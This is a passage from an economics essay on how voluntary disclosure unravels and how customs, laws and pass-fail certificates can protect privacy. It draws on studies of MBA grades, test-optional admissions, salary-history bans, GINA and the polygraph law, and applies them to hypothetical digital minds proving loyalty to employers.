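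The best students also have other ways to stand out. UCLA Anderson's agreement covers resumes, emails, phone calls and interviews, but lets students mention academic honors and their scores on the business school entrance exam. At Chicago, students compete for teaching assistant jobs, which employers take as a sign of excellence. These options give the students most likely to break the agreement less reason to do so. But they lower the average ability of the students who stay silent, so Gottlieb and Smetters expect them to reduce support for the agreement.

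*Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* (Floyd, Lee and Tomar, 2022) found that under these agreements, good grades still helped students get desirable employers, but less than before. Students put about 4.9% less effort into a given course than comparable students whose grades employers could see. The comparison group was part-time students at the same school, according to *New Study Explores The Role of Grades In MBA Recruiting* (Yang, 2022). Students with hidden grades also took harder courses, so their total study time was about the same. They were 7.6% more likely to take part in extracurricular activities.

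Employers, however, may have chosen less well without grades. Students stayed about 3.7 months less with their first employer and were 12.8% less likely to stay more than two years. These shorter stays don't prove that the first match was bad, because the students may also have made more contacts and found better jobs elsewhere. Still, a firm that couldn't ask about loyalty would have similar reasons to worry about whom it was hiring.

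This is probably the best evidence that a custom can hide a fact employers care about, but it comes from small groups whose members know each other and from employers who mostly cooperate.

### Applicants who withhold their test scores

Many American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit scores on the SAT, a standardized admissions test. In an early study of roughly 3,000 applicants, Gabrielle Chapman, Michael Conlin and Stacy Dickert-Conlin (2004) found that those with the highest scores submitted them, as theory predicts, but that unraveling stopped in the middle of the score range. Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold reasonably good scores. Peppet reports that the researchers suggested a norm against submitting might have developed in these groups because many of their members considered the test biased.

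Later evidence gives this explanation little support. In *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023) studied about 276,000 applicants to 50 colleges for entry in 2021, when the pandemic had led most colleges to make scores optional. They could see even the scores that applicants withheld. Applicants included a score in 44% of applications, and the share ranged from 25% among Black applicants to 57% among Asian applicants. But after controlling for scores, grades and other characteristics, they found only modest differences by race in how applicants decided whether to submit scores.

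Most applicants seem to have decided strategically whether to submit their scores. They were more likely to submit a score that was high for someone with their grades, and the same person would often send a score to one college and withhold it from another where it was relatively low. They were also less likely to submit low scores if they lived where the pandemic had made the test hard to take, since colleges might then assume they had no score. A norm could still have mattered in 2004, but applicants in 2021 had good enough reasons to withhold scores without one.

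One reason was that colleges promised not to penalize them. The promise was rather like a firm's resolution to ignore missing proofs, which an ordinary firm would be tempted to break. The colleges seem mostly to have kept it. Among applicants in the lowest quarter of scores, 56% of the colleges admitted those who withheld their scores at a rate at least three percentage points higher than those who submitted them. Only 14% did the reverse. (These comparisons don't adjust for grades, so they can't show exactly how colleges treated silence.)

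Colleges may also have made mistakes. Conlin and Dickert-Conlin (2017), in *Inference by college admission departments*, used data from two colleges where submitting test scores was optional. They estimated that admissions staff treated a missing score as weaker evidence of a low score than it was. The players who guessed too high in the number game made a similar mistake.

But silence hurt some applicants. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* that 46% of applicants to Dartmouth withheld their scores. High-scoring applicants from less advantaged backgrounds had a 2.9% chance of admission if they withheld their scores and a 10.2% chance if they submitted them, though the researchers could see only some of the withheld scores and had to estimate the rest. Dartmouth judges scores in context,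 so a 1400 is much more impressive from a small rural school where few students reach 1200. Many applicants from such schools probably didn't know this and thought their scores would count against them.

Dartmouth, MIT, Harvard and Yale have since gone back to requiring scores, according to The EDU Ledger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges*. When silence depends on the audience's promise, the audience can end that silence whenever it decides it needs the information.

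### Why beauty hasn't made everyone a nudist

Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote about the economics of privacy, observed that unraveling should lead everyone to go naked. Beautiful people would gain by showing more of their bodies, and observers would then think worse of anyone who stayed covered. A strong norm prevents this. Public violations are easy to notice, and nearly everyone who notices will disapprove, so k is high. People also gain less by undressing than the theory suggests, because their faces and figures are already visible.

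Peppet doubts that such norms can protect facts worth a lot of money. He thinks norms are better at suppressing gossip and nudity, which interest people but have little economic value. When a fact is valuable, some people will want to disclose it, so a norm against disclosure is less likely to develop. The model also implies this, since a sanction large enough to deter people from disclosing a fact for a little admiration may not deter them when a salary is at stake.

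Business school grades are an exception, because they affect pay and the custom has lasted anyway. But employers can still judge a student's ability from entrance exam scores, honors and interviews. If loyalty proofs were the only good evidence of loyalty, hiding them would hurt firms much more. The best applicants would also gain much more by breaking the custom, and they wouldn't have an honors list to satisfy them.

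### What reticence protects

Customs of silence can be valuable even when they keep no secrets. Thomas Nagel's *Concealment and Exposure* (2002) defends reticence as a condition of civilized life. People's inner lives are full of hostile, lustful and ridiculous thoughts, and they couldn't work or live together if they had to respond to all of them. Politeness lets them choose what to deal with openly. Nagel doesn't regard this as dishonest, because everyone knows the conventions. For example, a host knows that guests always praise the dinner, so a guest who praises a dull one isn't deceiving the host.

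Nagel's argument also covers facts that everyone already knows. Two colleagues may each know that the other dislikes them and still run a department together for twenty years, provided neither says so. If one does, it becomes hard to carry on without either quarreling or making up. The economic theory doesn't distinguish between knowing a fact and acknowledging it, because the audience in the theory acts on whatever it believes.

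Nagel thinks exposure does harm even when nobody disapproves. Someone who knows that others can see every impulse can't easily choose how to present themselves. If everyone's thoughts were visible, people might get used to them and stop minding. That tolerance might remove the shame, but people still couldn't easily choose what to show others.

This kind of reticence wouldn't protect a mind from a firm that has inferred its disloyalty, because the firm can say nothing and hire someone else. Reticence might do more to protect passing thoughts. A loyal employee may occasionally imagine emptying the safe, but a firm that knew this would learn little from it about what the employee will do. Such thoughts are embarrassing, but knowing them isn't worth much money, so by Peppet's reasoning a custom could protect them best. A firm might then want proof that a mind has no plan to steal, but consider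 it indecent to ask whether the mind has ever imagined stealing.

The custom would fail if employees who often imagined emptying the safe were even slightly more likely to do it. Insurers would want to know which employees imagined it, and those who never had such thoughts would be glad to tell them.

### Minds that can tell in secret

A custom against telling may be harder to enforce than one against nudity, which people can see. A digital mind could give a firm a proof in private, and it would face the sanction only if others found out. If k is 0.6, the custom survives only if others discover more than five in six of those who tell. If they discover one in ten, k has to be above 5, meaning the sanction for breaking a custom everyone else keeps must be more than five times what a perfect mind earns.

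The firm is the obvious witness, but it wants the proof and has no reason to report the mind that gave it. If the proof works like the demonstration with the colored balls, the firm couldn't prove to others that the mind had given one. Business students face a milder version of this problem, since only the interviewer hears what a student says. But the interviewer may be a graduate who once voted for the agreement, and is much more likely to disapprove than a hiring program.

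Minds that wanted to keep the custom could pose as employers and see who offered them a proof. Digital minds could do this easily by having thousands of copies act as recruiters, so a mind tempted to offer a proof could never be sure that an employer was real. They could also require each other to open their records to an inspector that reported only whether a mind had ever given a proof, but this would violate the right not to be inspected that the custom is meant to protect.

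Copies make punishment harder in another way. Disapproval works on people partly because they have to live with it afterwards. A mind could make a short-lived copy, have it prove the mind's loyalty to a firm, and then delete the copy. Anyone who discovered the breach would have to work out which mind the copy came from before punishing the original or its other copies.

Copies of the same mind can trust each other more than strangers can. A proof about one is strong evidence about the rest, so a group of copies has good reason to stop any member from telling without the group's consent. This helps groups with poor scores, which already wanted silence. But a group with excellent scores can coordinate its members in the same way to break the custom. Suppose the sanction is again 0.7 times the square of the share of minds that stay silent, and the minds with the best 30% of scores belong to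 a few large groups of copies. No mind gains by telling alone. If the groups all tell on the same day, the sanction drops by about half, to 0.34, and each of their members then does better by telling than by returning to silence. The other minds then tell too, and the sanction disappears.

Digital minds might instead bind themselves to silence with programs like those DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, which keep an agreement only with others that have verifiably joined it. But a mind that already knows it has an excellent score won't want to join, and without the best minds the agreement unravels as silence did. To last, the agreement would have to bind everyone by majority vote or bind minds before they learn their scores. A new mind that hasn't taken any tests could accept such an agreement fairly happily, even if it was already planning to steal from its employer.

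## Can the law stop disclosure from becoming compulsory?

A law can bind minds with excellent scores, which would never join a voluntary agreement to keep quiet. Unlike a custom among applicants, it can also bind the firm. Peppet distinguishes three kinds of rule. A "don't ask" rule forbids the audience from requesting a fact, a "don't tell" rule forbids people from revealing it, and a "don't use" rule forbids the audience from acting on it, however it found out.

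### Don't ask

American employers may not ask applicants about disabilities, and some states also forbid questions about religion or politics. Applicants can still volunteer these facts, so such rules help only because raising the subject is more awkward than answering a question. If that awkwardness feels like a loss of 0.05, it deters disclosure as much as an equal cost of proof would, and only the lowest tenth of minds stay silent.

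The best-studied case is salary history. Women who were underpaid in one job may carry the low figure into the next negotiation, so 21 states and 21 local governments had restricted questions about past pay by 2024. In *The Gender Disclosure Gap*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2024) surveyed about 1,000 American workers, half in November 2019 and half in May 2021. Of these workers, 28% always disclose their salary, even if nobody asks, 52% disclose it only if asked, and 19% never do. Besides the 28% who always disclose, another 47% would volunteer their salary if enough other candidates did. About 63% would rather reveal an unflattering salary than be among the last 10% who stay silent.

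Volunteering rose by 6 to 8 percentage points between the two surveys, but Agan and colleagues don't claim that the bans caused this. Men volunteered more often than women, even among people with similar pay. In New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, an employer may check a figure an applicant volunteers and use it to set the new salary, so a well-paid applicant still has good reason to mention it.

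In *Salary History and Employer Demand* (2023), the same economists tested what employers conclude from silence. They hired hundreds of recruiters to assess more than 2,000 applications for a software job, without telling them that the applicants were fictitious. The recruiters assumed that candidates who didn't disclose a salary were less able and had weaker competing offers, so they offered these candidates less money. But they also called them back more often, apparently because they expected them to be cheap. The recruiters penalized women less than men for silence. That may be sensible, because women at every salary level are less comfortable disclosing, so their silence is weaker evidence of low pay.

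It is less clear whether salary history bans have failed. *US Salary History Bans* (Sinha, 2022) found that applicants volunteered their pay less often once employers couldn't ask, and that the gender pay gap narrowed by 2 percentage points. *Salary History Bans, Job Mobility, and Pay Gaps* (Sran, Vetter and Walsh, 2020) found that wages rose for both men and women, but that the gap didn't narrow among new hires and widened overall. If volunteering spreads slowly, a ban will look more effective in its first few years than it is.

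### When employers guess instead

"Ban the box" laws had a different problem. They remove the question about criminal convictions from job application forms, though employers can usually ask later. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. When the form had the box, men without a record were 63% more likely to get a callback than men with one.

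But removing the criminal-record box from job applications hurt some of the people it was supposed to help. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that companies called back 11.5% of white applicants and 10.7% of Black applicants before they dropped the box, and 14.8% and 10.4% afterwards. White men with records gained a lot, while Black men without records lost callbacks. Agan and Starr think that employers who couldn't see who had a record guessed from race, and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

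The effect on employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, estimated that the laws reduced the employment rate of young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in the earlier paper's record of the laws. The result held in the smaller survey but not in the larger one.

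This is roughly the reverse of what Wozniak found with drug tests, which gave Black workers a way to refute a false suspicion of drug use. In principle, a man without a record can still volunteer the fact, but it would be unusual to write "no felony convictions" at the top of a resume. If firms couldn't ask AI systems for proof of loyalty, they might similarly avoid every system from an unfamiliar developer, including the loyal ones.

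### Don't tell

A ban on disclosure stops unraveling at its first step, because the best types can't leave the silent group. The United States has such a ban for banks. Government examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the bank may not publish its grade. If it could, banks with good grades would announce them and depositors would run from the others, including weak banks that might have survived with some help. Some insurers had been asking for the grades when they sold liability cover for bank directors, and in 2005 regulators reminded banks not to disclose them.

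Peppet doubts this would work for people. Banks are used to close regulation, and a bank run can do enormous damage, but a law against putting a true statement about yourself on your resume would be bizarre. In the United States, it would probably also violate the constitutional right to free speech. The whole burden would fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The mind with a score of 100 would have to accept $50 a day and could face punishment for proving it deserved more.

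Even an effective ban on disclosure leaves other ways to convey the fact. Some elite American colleges promise to admit students without considering whether they need financial aid. They don't ask about need or accept applications that mention it. But they also let students apply early if they promise to attend when admitted. Students who need aid are less likely to apply early, because they want to compare offers. Peppet cites a study by Matthew Kim showing that a college can therefore limit its spending on aid by admitting more of the early applicants, without learning which individual students need money.

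A firm that couldn't receive loyalty proofs could still screen for loyalty by holding back most of an employee's pay for five years. A mind that planned to steal the client list in its first month would probably turn the job down, but so would an honest mind that needed the money now. Delayed pay is therefore a worse test of loyalty than the proof it replaced.

### Don't use

If a "don't use" rule forbids the firm to act on a loyalty proof, the mind with a score of 100 gains nothing by giving one. It stays silent, and so does everyone else, so silence no longer suggests a bad score. The rule works even if the firm learns the score from somebody else, and it does so without forbidding anyone to disclose it. That is why Peppet thinks "don't use" rules are the best way to stop unraveling.

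To protect silence, the law must stop a firm from rewarding favorable proofs as well as from penalizing silence. Suppose the firm must pay silent minds $50 but may pay the others whatever they prove they are worth. The minds that score 75 and 100 then prove their scores, and the firm pays out $325 a day for work worth $250. It would soon find a reason to hire only minds with proofs. A criminal court can protect silence just by forbidding the penalty, because it doesn't have to make a profit. An American judge must tell jurors, if the defendant asks, not to treat a refusal to testify as evidence of guilt.

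A "don't use" rule can also drive away the best minds. Suppose each of the five minds could work for itself and earn 60% of its score in dollars. The mind with 100 leaves, because it can make $60 alone and the common wage is only $50. The wage then falls to $37.50, the average for the other four, so the mind with 75 leaves to make $45 alone. This continues until only the mind with 0 is left. If self-employment paid 40% of the score instead, the best mind could make only $40 alone, so all five would stay. The rule therefore needs wide coverage, or a market that the best minds can't easily do without.

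Peppet's main example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA). It forbids health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide whom to cover, and employers from using it in hiring, firing or pay. With some exceptions, neither may ask for it. A customer with excellent genetic test results can't get a discount for showing them, so an insurer has no reason to think worse of customers who show nothing.

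The ban on asking applies even when the answer would clear someone. Atlas Logistics, a grocery warehouse company in Georgia, asked two workers for cheek swabs to find out who kept leaving feces on its premises. Their DNA didn't match. They sued under GINA, and in 2015 a jury awarded them about $2.2 million, although the company had learned nothing about their health.

But GINA doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 workers. It also doesn't protect people once a genetic disease has appeared, although other laws may. In most states, a life insurer can still ask about a genetic test and charge more because of the result, though Florida forbade this in 2020. Insurers make a serious argument that, if the ban were extended, people who learned they had a fatal gene would buy large policies at the ordinary price. Premiums would then rise, and some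 healthy customers would leave, as the best minds did in the example.

A ban on use is also hard to enforce, since an employer who has seen a forbidden fact can always give another reason for a rejection. Enforcement might be easier with hiring software, because a regulator could submit the same application with and without a loyalty proof and see whether the answer changed. Agan and Starr needed thousands of applications to detect discrimination by human recruiters, but a regulator could repeat the test on one program as often as it liked.

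### Why lawmakers hesitate

Congress considered GINA for more than a decade. Peppet thinks such laws are hard to pass because they forbid a deal that both sides want. A careful driver wants to show an insurer their driving record, the insurer wants to offer a discount, and a legislator who supports a ban has to explain why they shouldn't. The people who gain from disclosure tend to be educated and well off, and they will lobby against the ban alongside the firms. Each new disclosure looks harmless or even useful by itself, as when a device checks drivers for alcohol.

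Some opponents of disclosure have something to hide, and legislators can easily ignore them. Peppet notes that the strongest bans on using information cover traits that people can't change, such as race, sex and genes. Disloyalty looks more like a choice, so critics could easily say that a law keeping employers from learning about it protects thieves.

Lawmakers sometimes move quickly when a threat is easy to picture. Several states barred employers from requiring chips under the skin before employers had really tried it. In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed limits on how employers can use AI to watch workers, as Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. But he vetoed a bill to ban the sale of sensitive data such as people's locations. According to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*, he considered a "categorical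 ban" to be "a step too far."

### The polygraph law

One American law deals with something close to the loyalty proof. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test. They also may not use or accept the results of one, or punish anyone for refusing. An applicant may legally offer a favorable result, but a covered employer who accepts it breaks the law. This removes the reward for volunteering a result, which stops employers from inferring that an applicant who stays silent has something to hide.

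The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 covers polygraphs, voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge a person's honesty. A brain scanner used for that purpose would probably count. An employer couldn't get around the law by using a proof that reveals only one fact, since the employer would still be using the result of the test. The Act doesn't cover written honesty questionnaires, because they involve no device, and many employers turned to them after it passed.

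The act has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to federal, state or local government, and federal agencies can also test some contractors who work on defense and intelligence. Private employers can request a polygraph test when they are investigating a theft or similar loss and reasonably suspect a worker who had access to the property. Some security companies can test applicants, and companies that make or distribute controlled drugs can test applicants for jobs with access to those drugs. Under these private exemptions, an employer can't reject or fire someone solely for refusing, but it can count the refusal together with other evidence, so silence is only partly protected in the jobs where loyalty matters most.

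The law passed partly because polygraphs are unreliable. Its supporters could speak for honest workers who had lost jobs because they were nervous, and who were much more sympathetic victims than thieves. A highly accurate loyalty test would remove this argument. Lawmakers would then have to protect mental privacy for its own sake, and employers would have a much better case for an exemption.

### Consent to a brain scan

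Newer laws on brain data are mostly weaker. Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont had passed one by mid-2026, and Pluribus News reported that a bill in Delaware was awaiting the governor's signature. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) reports that Colorado and Montana require a company to get express consent before it collects or uses neural data, and to give people another chance to refuse before it shares the data.

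This should stop the maker of a meditation headband from quietly selling its customers' brain recordings. It doesn't stop unraveling, which happens entirely by consent. An employer may still prefer applicants who agree to a scan.

Some of the laws may not cover a loyalty scan. Arnold & Porter's *Neural data privacy regulation* (2025) points out that Colorado's definition covers only data used to identify someone. A firm that scans an applicant usually knows the applicant's name already, so it has little need to use the scan for identification. The privacy acts that Colorado and Connecticut amended also generally exclude people acting as job applicants. California's act covers applicants and forbids retaliation against those who use their rights under it. But these are mainly rights over data a company already has, such as the right to have it deleted. They don't include a right to be considered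 for a job without providing any data.

California's law also leaves out data inferred from non-neural sources, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). An employer could therefore estimate an applicant's loyalty from typing patterns or a recorded interview without using neural data. Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) argues that laws about neural data alone can't protect the privacy of the mind, because so much other data reveals mental activity. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) recommends laws based on how neurodata is used, largely so that they don't obstruct basic research. Such laws could also stop unraveling if they covered employers and insurers.

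A California bill, AB 1883, comes closer to the polygraph law. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (August 2026), it would prohibit employers from collecting brain data except for safety. A firm under such a rule couldn't accept a scan even from an eager applicant, so it would have no reason to penalize anyone for not providing one. The safety exception could be wide, though. Some trucking and mining companies already use headbands that detect fatigue, and a power plant owner might well argue that disloyal staff are a safety risk too.

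Federal law does little to fill the gaps. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law, and Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission has to pursue unfair or deceptive practices case by case. An employer's open request for a scan would not be deceptive.

In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, in which it insists on consent and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. But the recommendation isn't binding, so it can't stop an employer from rejecting people who refuse a scan unless a country makes that illegal.

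All these rules were written for human beings. An em that refused a loyalty test would first have to persuade a court that the polygraph law covered it as an employee or applicant. An AI system would be even less likely to be protected, since the company that runs it can test it without asking, and most lawmakers would probably rather require such tests than forbid them.

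## Does a pass-or-fail certificate limit what must be revealed?

A police certificate of a clean record doesn't show how close its holder ever came to an arrest. A loyalty test could work the same way if a laboratory scored each mind, certified those above a passing mark and destroyed the scores. The most loyal minds could still legally tell a firm how loyal they are, but their only evidence would be the same certificate as every other mind that passed.

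A pass-or-fail certificate is coarse, meaning it gives a range of scores instead of an exact one. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as before, and the certificate is free. If the pass mark is m, minds that pass have an average score of (1 + m)/2, and minds that fail have an average of m/2. A pass is therefore worth 0.5 more than a fail, whatever the pass mark.

Now suppose that minds can also buy exact proof elsewhere. The best mind in each group would gain the most from it. A perfect mind would gain 1 − (1 + m)/2 = (1 − m)/2, and a mind that only just failed would gain m − m/2 = m/2.

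| Mark | Pay for a pass | Pay for a fail | Best passer's gain from exact proof | Best failure's gain from exact proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Nobody buys exact proof if it costs more than the larger of the two gains. With a mark of 0.5, a cost of 0.25 is enough to deter everyone, half the 0.5 needed without a certificate.

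If exact proof costs only 0.1, the certificate slows disclosure without stopping it. Minds above 0.7 pay to leave the group that passed, and minds between 0.2 and 0.5 pay to leave the group that failed. The other 40% keep their exact scores private, compared with 20% if there were no certificate. If exact proof is free, both groups unravel completely and the certificate might as well not exist. (The exception is the one that Shishkin and colleagues study, where the firm has only a few possible decisions to make.)

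A high pass mark protects minds that pass from having to reveal more but exposes those that fail, and a low mark does the reverse. With a mark of 0.9, even a perfect mind wouldn't pay 0.1 to distinguish itself from the others that passed, but every mind between 0.2 and 0.9 would pay it to distinguish itself from the worst failures.

### Why hide a score after measuring it?

An appliance's electricity use must be measured before it can carry the American Energy Star label, but the label doesn't give the figure. A certifier might withhold a measurement like this to make more money. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard, and that it can still capture much of the value of the trade.

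Because scores are spread evenly, a pass is worth 0.5 more than a fail wherever the laboratory sets the mark. The laboratory can therefore charge almost 0.5 at any mark, so it chooses the one that the most minds can pass, just above zero. Nearly every mind then pays nearly 0.5, because the firm would assume that a mind without a certificate was one of the few that failed. If the laboratory sold exact scores instead, its best fee would be 0.25, and half of the minds would pay it, so it would earn an average of only 0.125 across all minds. The pass-or-fail certificate reveals very little about the minds' scores, but its fee takes almost everything they earn.

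Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, studied a certifier that wants the public to know as much as possible. It may still do best to withhold scores, because taking the test takes time and effort, and a mediocre candidate won't take it if the score would reveal that it is mediocre. A plain pass groups that candidate with the best ones, so more candidates apply.

Suppose that taking the test lowers a mind's payoff by 0.4, whatever the laboratory reports, and that no other proof is available. The last column below gives the typical error in the audience's estimate of a score (the square root of the average squared error).

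| What the laboratory reports | Minds that take the test | Minds whose exact score stays private | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 100% | 0.29 |
| Exact scores | Above 0.8 | 80% | 0.21 |
| A pass above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 100% | 0.14 |
| A pass above 0.4, exact scores above 0.8 | Above 0.4 | 80% | 0.10 |

A pass-fail certificate keeps every exact score private and still informs the audience better than exact scores do. Harbaugh and Rasmusen use the term "honors" grading for a scheme that ranks the top few and merely passes the rest, as schools do with their graduates. They proved that if testing has any cost, either honors or pass-fail grading informs the audience best, and exact grading never does.

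If minds do take the pass-or-fail test, every mind is worse off with a pass mark of 0.5 than with exact scores. When the laboratory reports exact scores, an untested mind gets 0.4 and a perfect one keeps 0.6. With the pass mark, a mind that passes keeps 0.35 and one that doesn't gets 0.25. If the minds could all agree not to take the test, each would get 0.5, and none would gain by taking it alone as long as the firm valued a pass at 0.75.

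A pass-or-fail certificate can even lead minds to disclose when exact proof would not. Suppose that high scores are more common than low ones, so that the average is 2/3, and that the test costs 0.5. A mind with a perfect score of 1 would gain only 1/3 by proving it, which is less than the test costs, so no mind proves its exact score. But with a pass mark of 1/3, there can be a stable outcome in which every mind above the mark, about 89% of the total, takes the test, because the few that don't take it are valued so low.

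Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked their explanation against environmental labels in rich countries. Only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. The sample of compulsory labels is tiny, but the difference makes sense because a government that can order firms to take part doesn't have to coax them. Camera reviewers, who don't need the manufacturer's permission, also publish detailed scores.

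Certifiers may therefore offer coarse certificates to minds that nobody can test without their consent. An AI system sold to the public is more like a camera, because anyone can buy access, test it and publish the exact result.

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, reach a similar conclusion for sellers who don't know their own quality and a certifier who sets a fee for profit. A certifier offering a very precise certificate may charge so much that only some sellers buy it, so a less precise one can leave the market better informed. They note that credit ratings, which use about twenty grades, cover only about half of American municipal bonds, while Energy Star covers 96% of the dishwasher market. This comparison is only weak support, since bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways.

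### The exam that stopped reporting scores

American doctors take a licensing exam in several parts, called Steps. Step 1 tests basic science, and for years residency programs, where new doctors train, used its three-digit score to decide whom to interview. Step 1 became pass-fail on January 26, 2022. *The Impact of United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 1* describes the aim as reducing the emphasis on these scores and getting programs to consider applicants as a whole.

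Step 2 CK, a later test of clinical knowledge, kept its numerical scores. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches applicants with residencies, asks program directors what they consider when choosing whom to interview. In NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024), a Step 1 pass was the most common answer, at 90%, followed by two kinds of recommendation letter. In NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026), the Step 2 CK score came first, at 89%, just ahead of the Step 1 pass at 87%. In the later survey, 76% of programs required graduates of ordinary American medical schools to have taken Step 2 CK, and about a quarter of those programs set a target score. Only 18% of directors answered the first survey and 13% the second, so the small differences may not mean much.

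Students seem to have noticed the shift too. According to Radiology Business' *New data show radiology program directors favoring this factor when selecting residents*, Step 2 CK scores rose by about 7 points in four years because students were studying harder for the exam. A score of 250 went from above average to below average among radiology applicants from those schools.

Step 2 CK scores already mattered before the change. *Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* used applicant data from 2018 to 2024 and found that these scores consistently predicted interviews, though honors in hospital placements were a stronger predictor in most fields. Some selectors have also turned to evidence that students can do little to change. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* mentions the strength of recommendation letters and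 the national ranking of the applicant's medical school.

Step 1 resembles the first row of the earlier table, with a passing mark so low that about nine in ten pass. The best students gain the most from another way to stand out, and they had one in Step 2 CK, which they would need to take anyway. The change kept Step 1 scores private, which helps a student who was weak in basic science and strong on the wards, but programs could still rank students by number.

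Pass-fail scoring also made things worse for students near the bottom. *Assessing the Impact of USMLE Step 1 Going Pass-Fail* reports that the overall pass rate fell from 88% in 2021 to 82% in 2022. Students probably studied less once extra points stopped counting, although the examiners had also raised the pass mark slightly. A failure stays visible even after a student retakes the exam. The American Medical Association's *After Step 1 scoring change, what residency programs look for now* reports that 77% of residency directors in the 2024 survey considered failed attempts at either Step.

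### When certifiers keep failures secret

Most academic journals don't reveal which papers they have rejected. An author can try the best journal first and then move down the list. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) worked out how hiding rejections affects certificates of different ranks.

Suppose half the minds looking for work are excellent, worth $100 a day to a firm, and the other half are adequate, worth $40. None yet knows which kind it is. A strict laboratory certifies only excellent minds, while a lenient one certifies both kinds. A mind that fails the strict test loses time, which reduces the value of its later pay by a tenth.

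If all the minds went straight to the lenient laboratory, each would get $70. But any one of them could do better by secretly trying the strict laboratory first. It would have an even chance of getting $100 or getting $70 after a delay, which is worth $63, for an average of $81.50. So they all try the strict laboratory first. The firm realizes that a mind with the lenient certificate has failed the strict test, and pays it $40, which is worth $36 after the delay. The minds now average $68, less than the $70 each would have had if none had tried the strict laboratory.

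Publishing rejections can prevent this. A mind that tries the strict laboratory still expects $68, but one that goes straight to the lenient laboratory can now show that it was never rejected and get $70. If they all do this, the firm never learns which minds are excellent. Farhi and colleagues find that, in their model, requiring rejections to be disclosed never hurts sellers as a group and can leave buyers knowing less.

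Cheap exact grading can also end the waste, but it reduces privacy. If a third laboratory reported the exact result at the first attempt, minds would receive $70 on average with no delay. They would prefer it to the strict laboratory if it cost less than $2 extra. Farhi and colleagues conclude that if fine grading costs nothing, pass-fail certificates survive only where sellers dislike having their exact quality known, for instance because they are risk-averse.

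Disclosure also depends on who chooses the certifier. Sellers usually do, and certifiers that want their business hide failures. Farhi and colleagues suggest that college entrance exams report exact scores because colleges decide which exams to accept. Even so, in 2009 the makers of the SAT began letting students choose which attempts to report, and critics suspected them of copying a rival exam that already allowed this. A firm with a thousand applicants would likewise decide which certificates to accept, and would have little reason to accept one that showed only a pass.

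### How yes-or-no answers add up

If one laboratory certifies minds above 0.5, another can attract customers by setting its pass mark at 0.75. Minds above 0.75 take the harder test, which raises their estimated quality from 0.75 to 0.875, while the estimate for minds between the two marks falls to 0.625. A third laboratory can then split one of these groups again. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite a model by Lerner and Tirole with a certifier for every possible standard, in which each firm picks the hardest standard it can meet and so reveals its quality exactly.

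Competition doesn't have to go that far. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli 2019) models credit rating agencies and finds that the leading agency sets a high standard and its rival a low one, which leaves fairly broad groups. But new tests for digital minds should be cheap to design and run, since a laboratory can try them on thousands of copies. That makes it easier for new laboratories to enter with standards in between.

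Seven certificates with well-chosen pass marks are enough to locate any score to within a hundredth, because each answer can halve the range that remains. Repeated questions also limit the privacy offered by the inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose, which reports one answer and forgets everything else. If it returned every day with a slightly different question, its employer could gradually work out the score from its reports.

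Retesting has a similar effect when the test is imperfect. Suppose a mind's chance of passing each attempt equals its score, so that a mind with a score of 0.7 passes 70% of the time. If each mind gets one attempt, those that pass have an average score of 0.67 and those that fail average 0.33. If each can try three times and hide its failures, the average falls to 0.60 for minds with a certificate and 0.20 for those without one.

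If the firm can see failed attempts, it can grade minds by how many attempts they needed, even though the laboratory reports only passes and fails. Minds that pass the first time average 0.67, those that pass the second time 0.50, those that pass the third time 0.40, and those that never pass 0.20. Minds could avoid this only if the laboratory allowed a single attempt, which would be hard on those that failed by bad luck.

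### Who sets the mark?

Most minds benefit when the pass mark rises. Suppose it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Minds above 0.6 now belong to a more select group, so their payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Minds below 0.5 are now grouped with some better ones, so theirs rises from 0.25 to 0.30. Only the tenth of minds in between lose, as their payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.30. Harbaugh and Rasmusen illustrate the effect with a joke about a professor whose move between universities raises the average quality of both.

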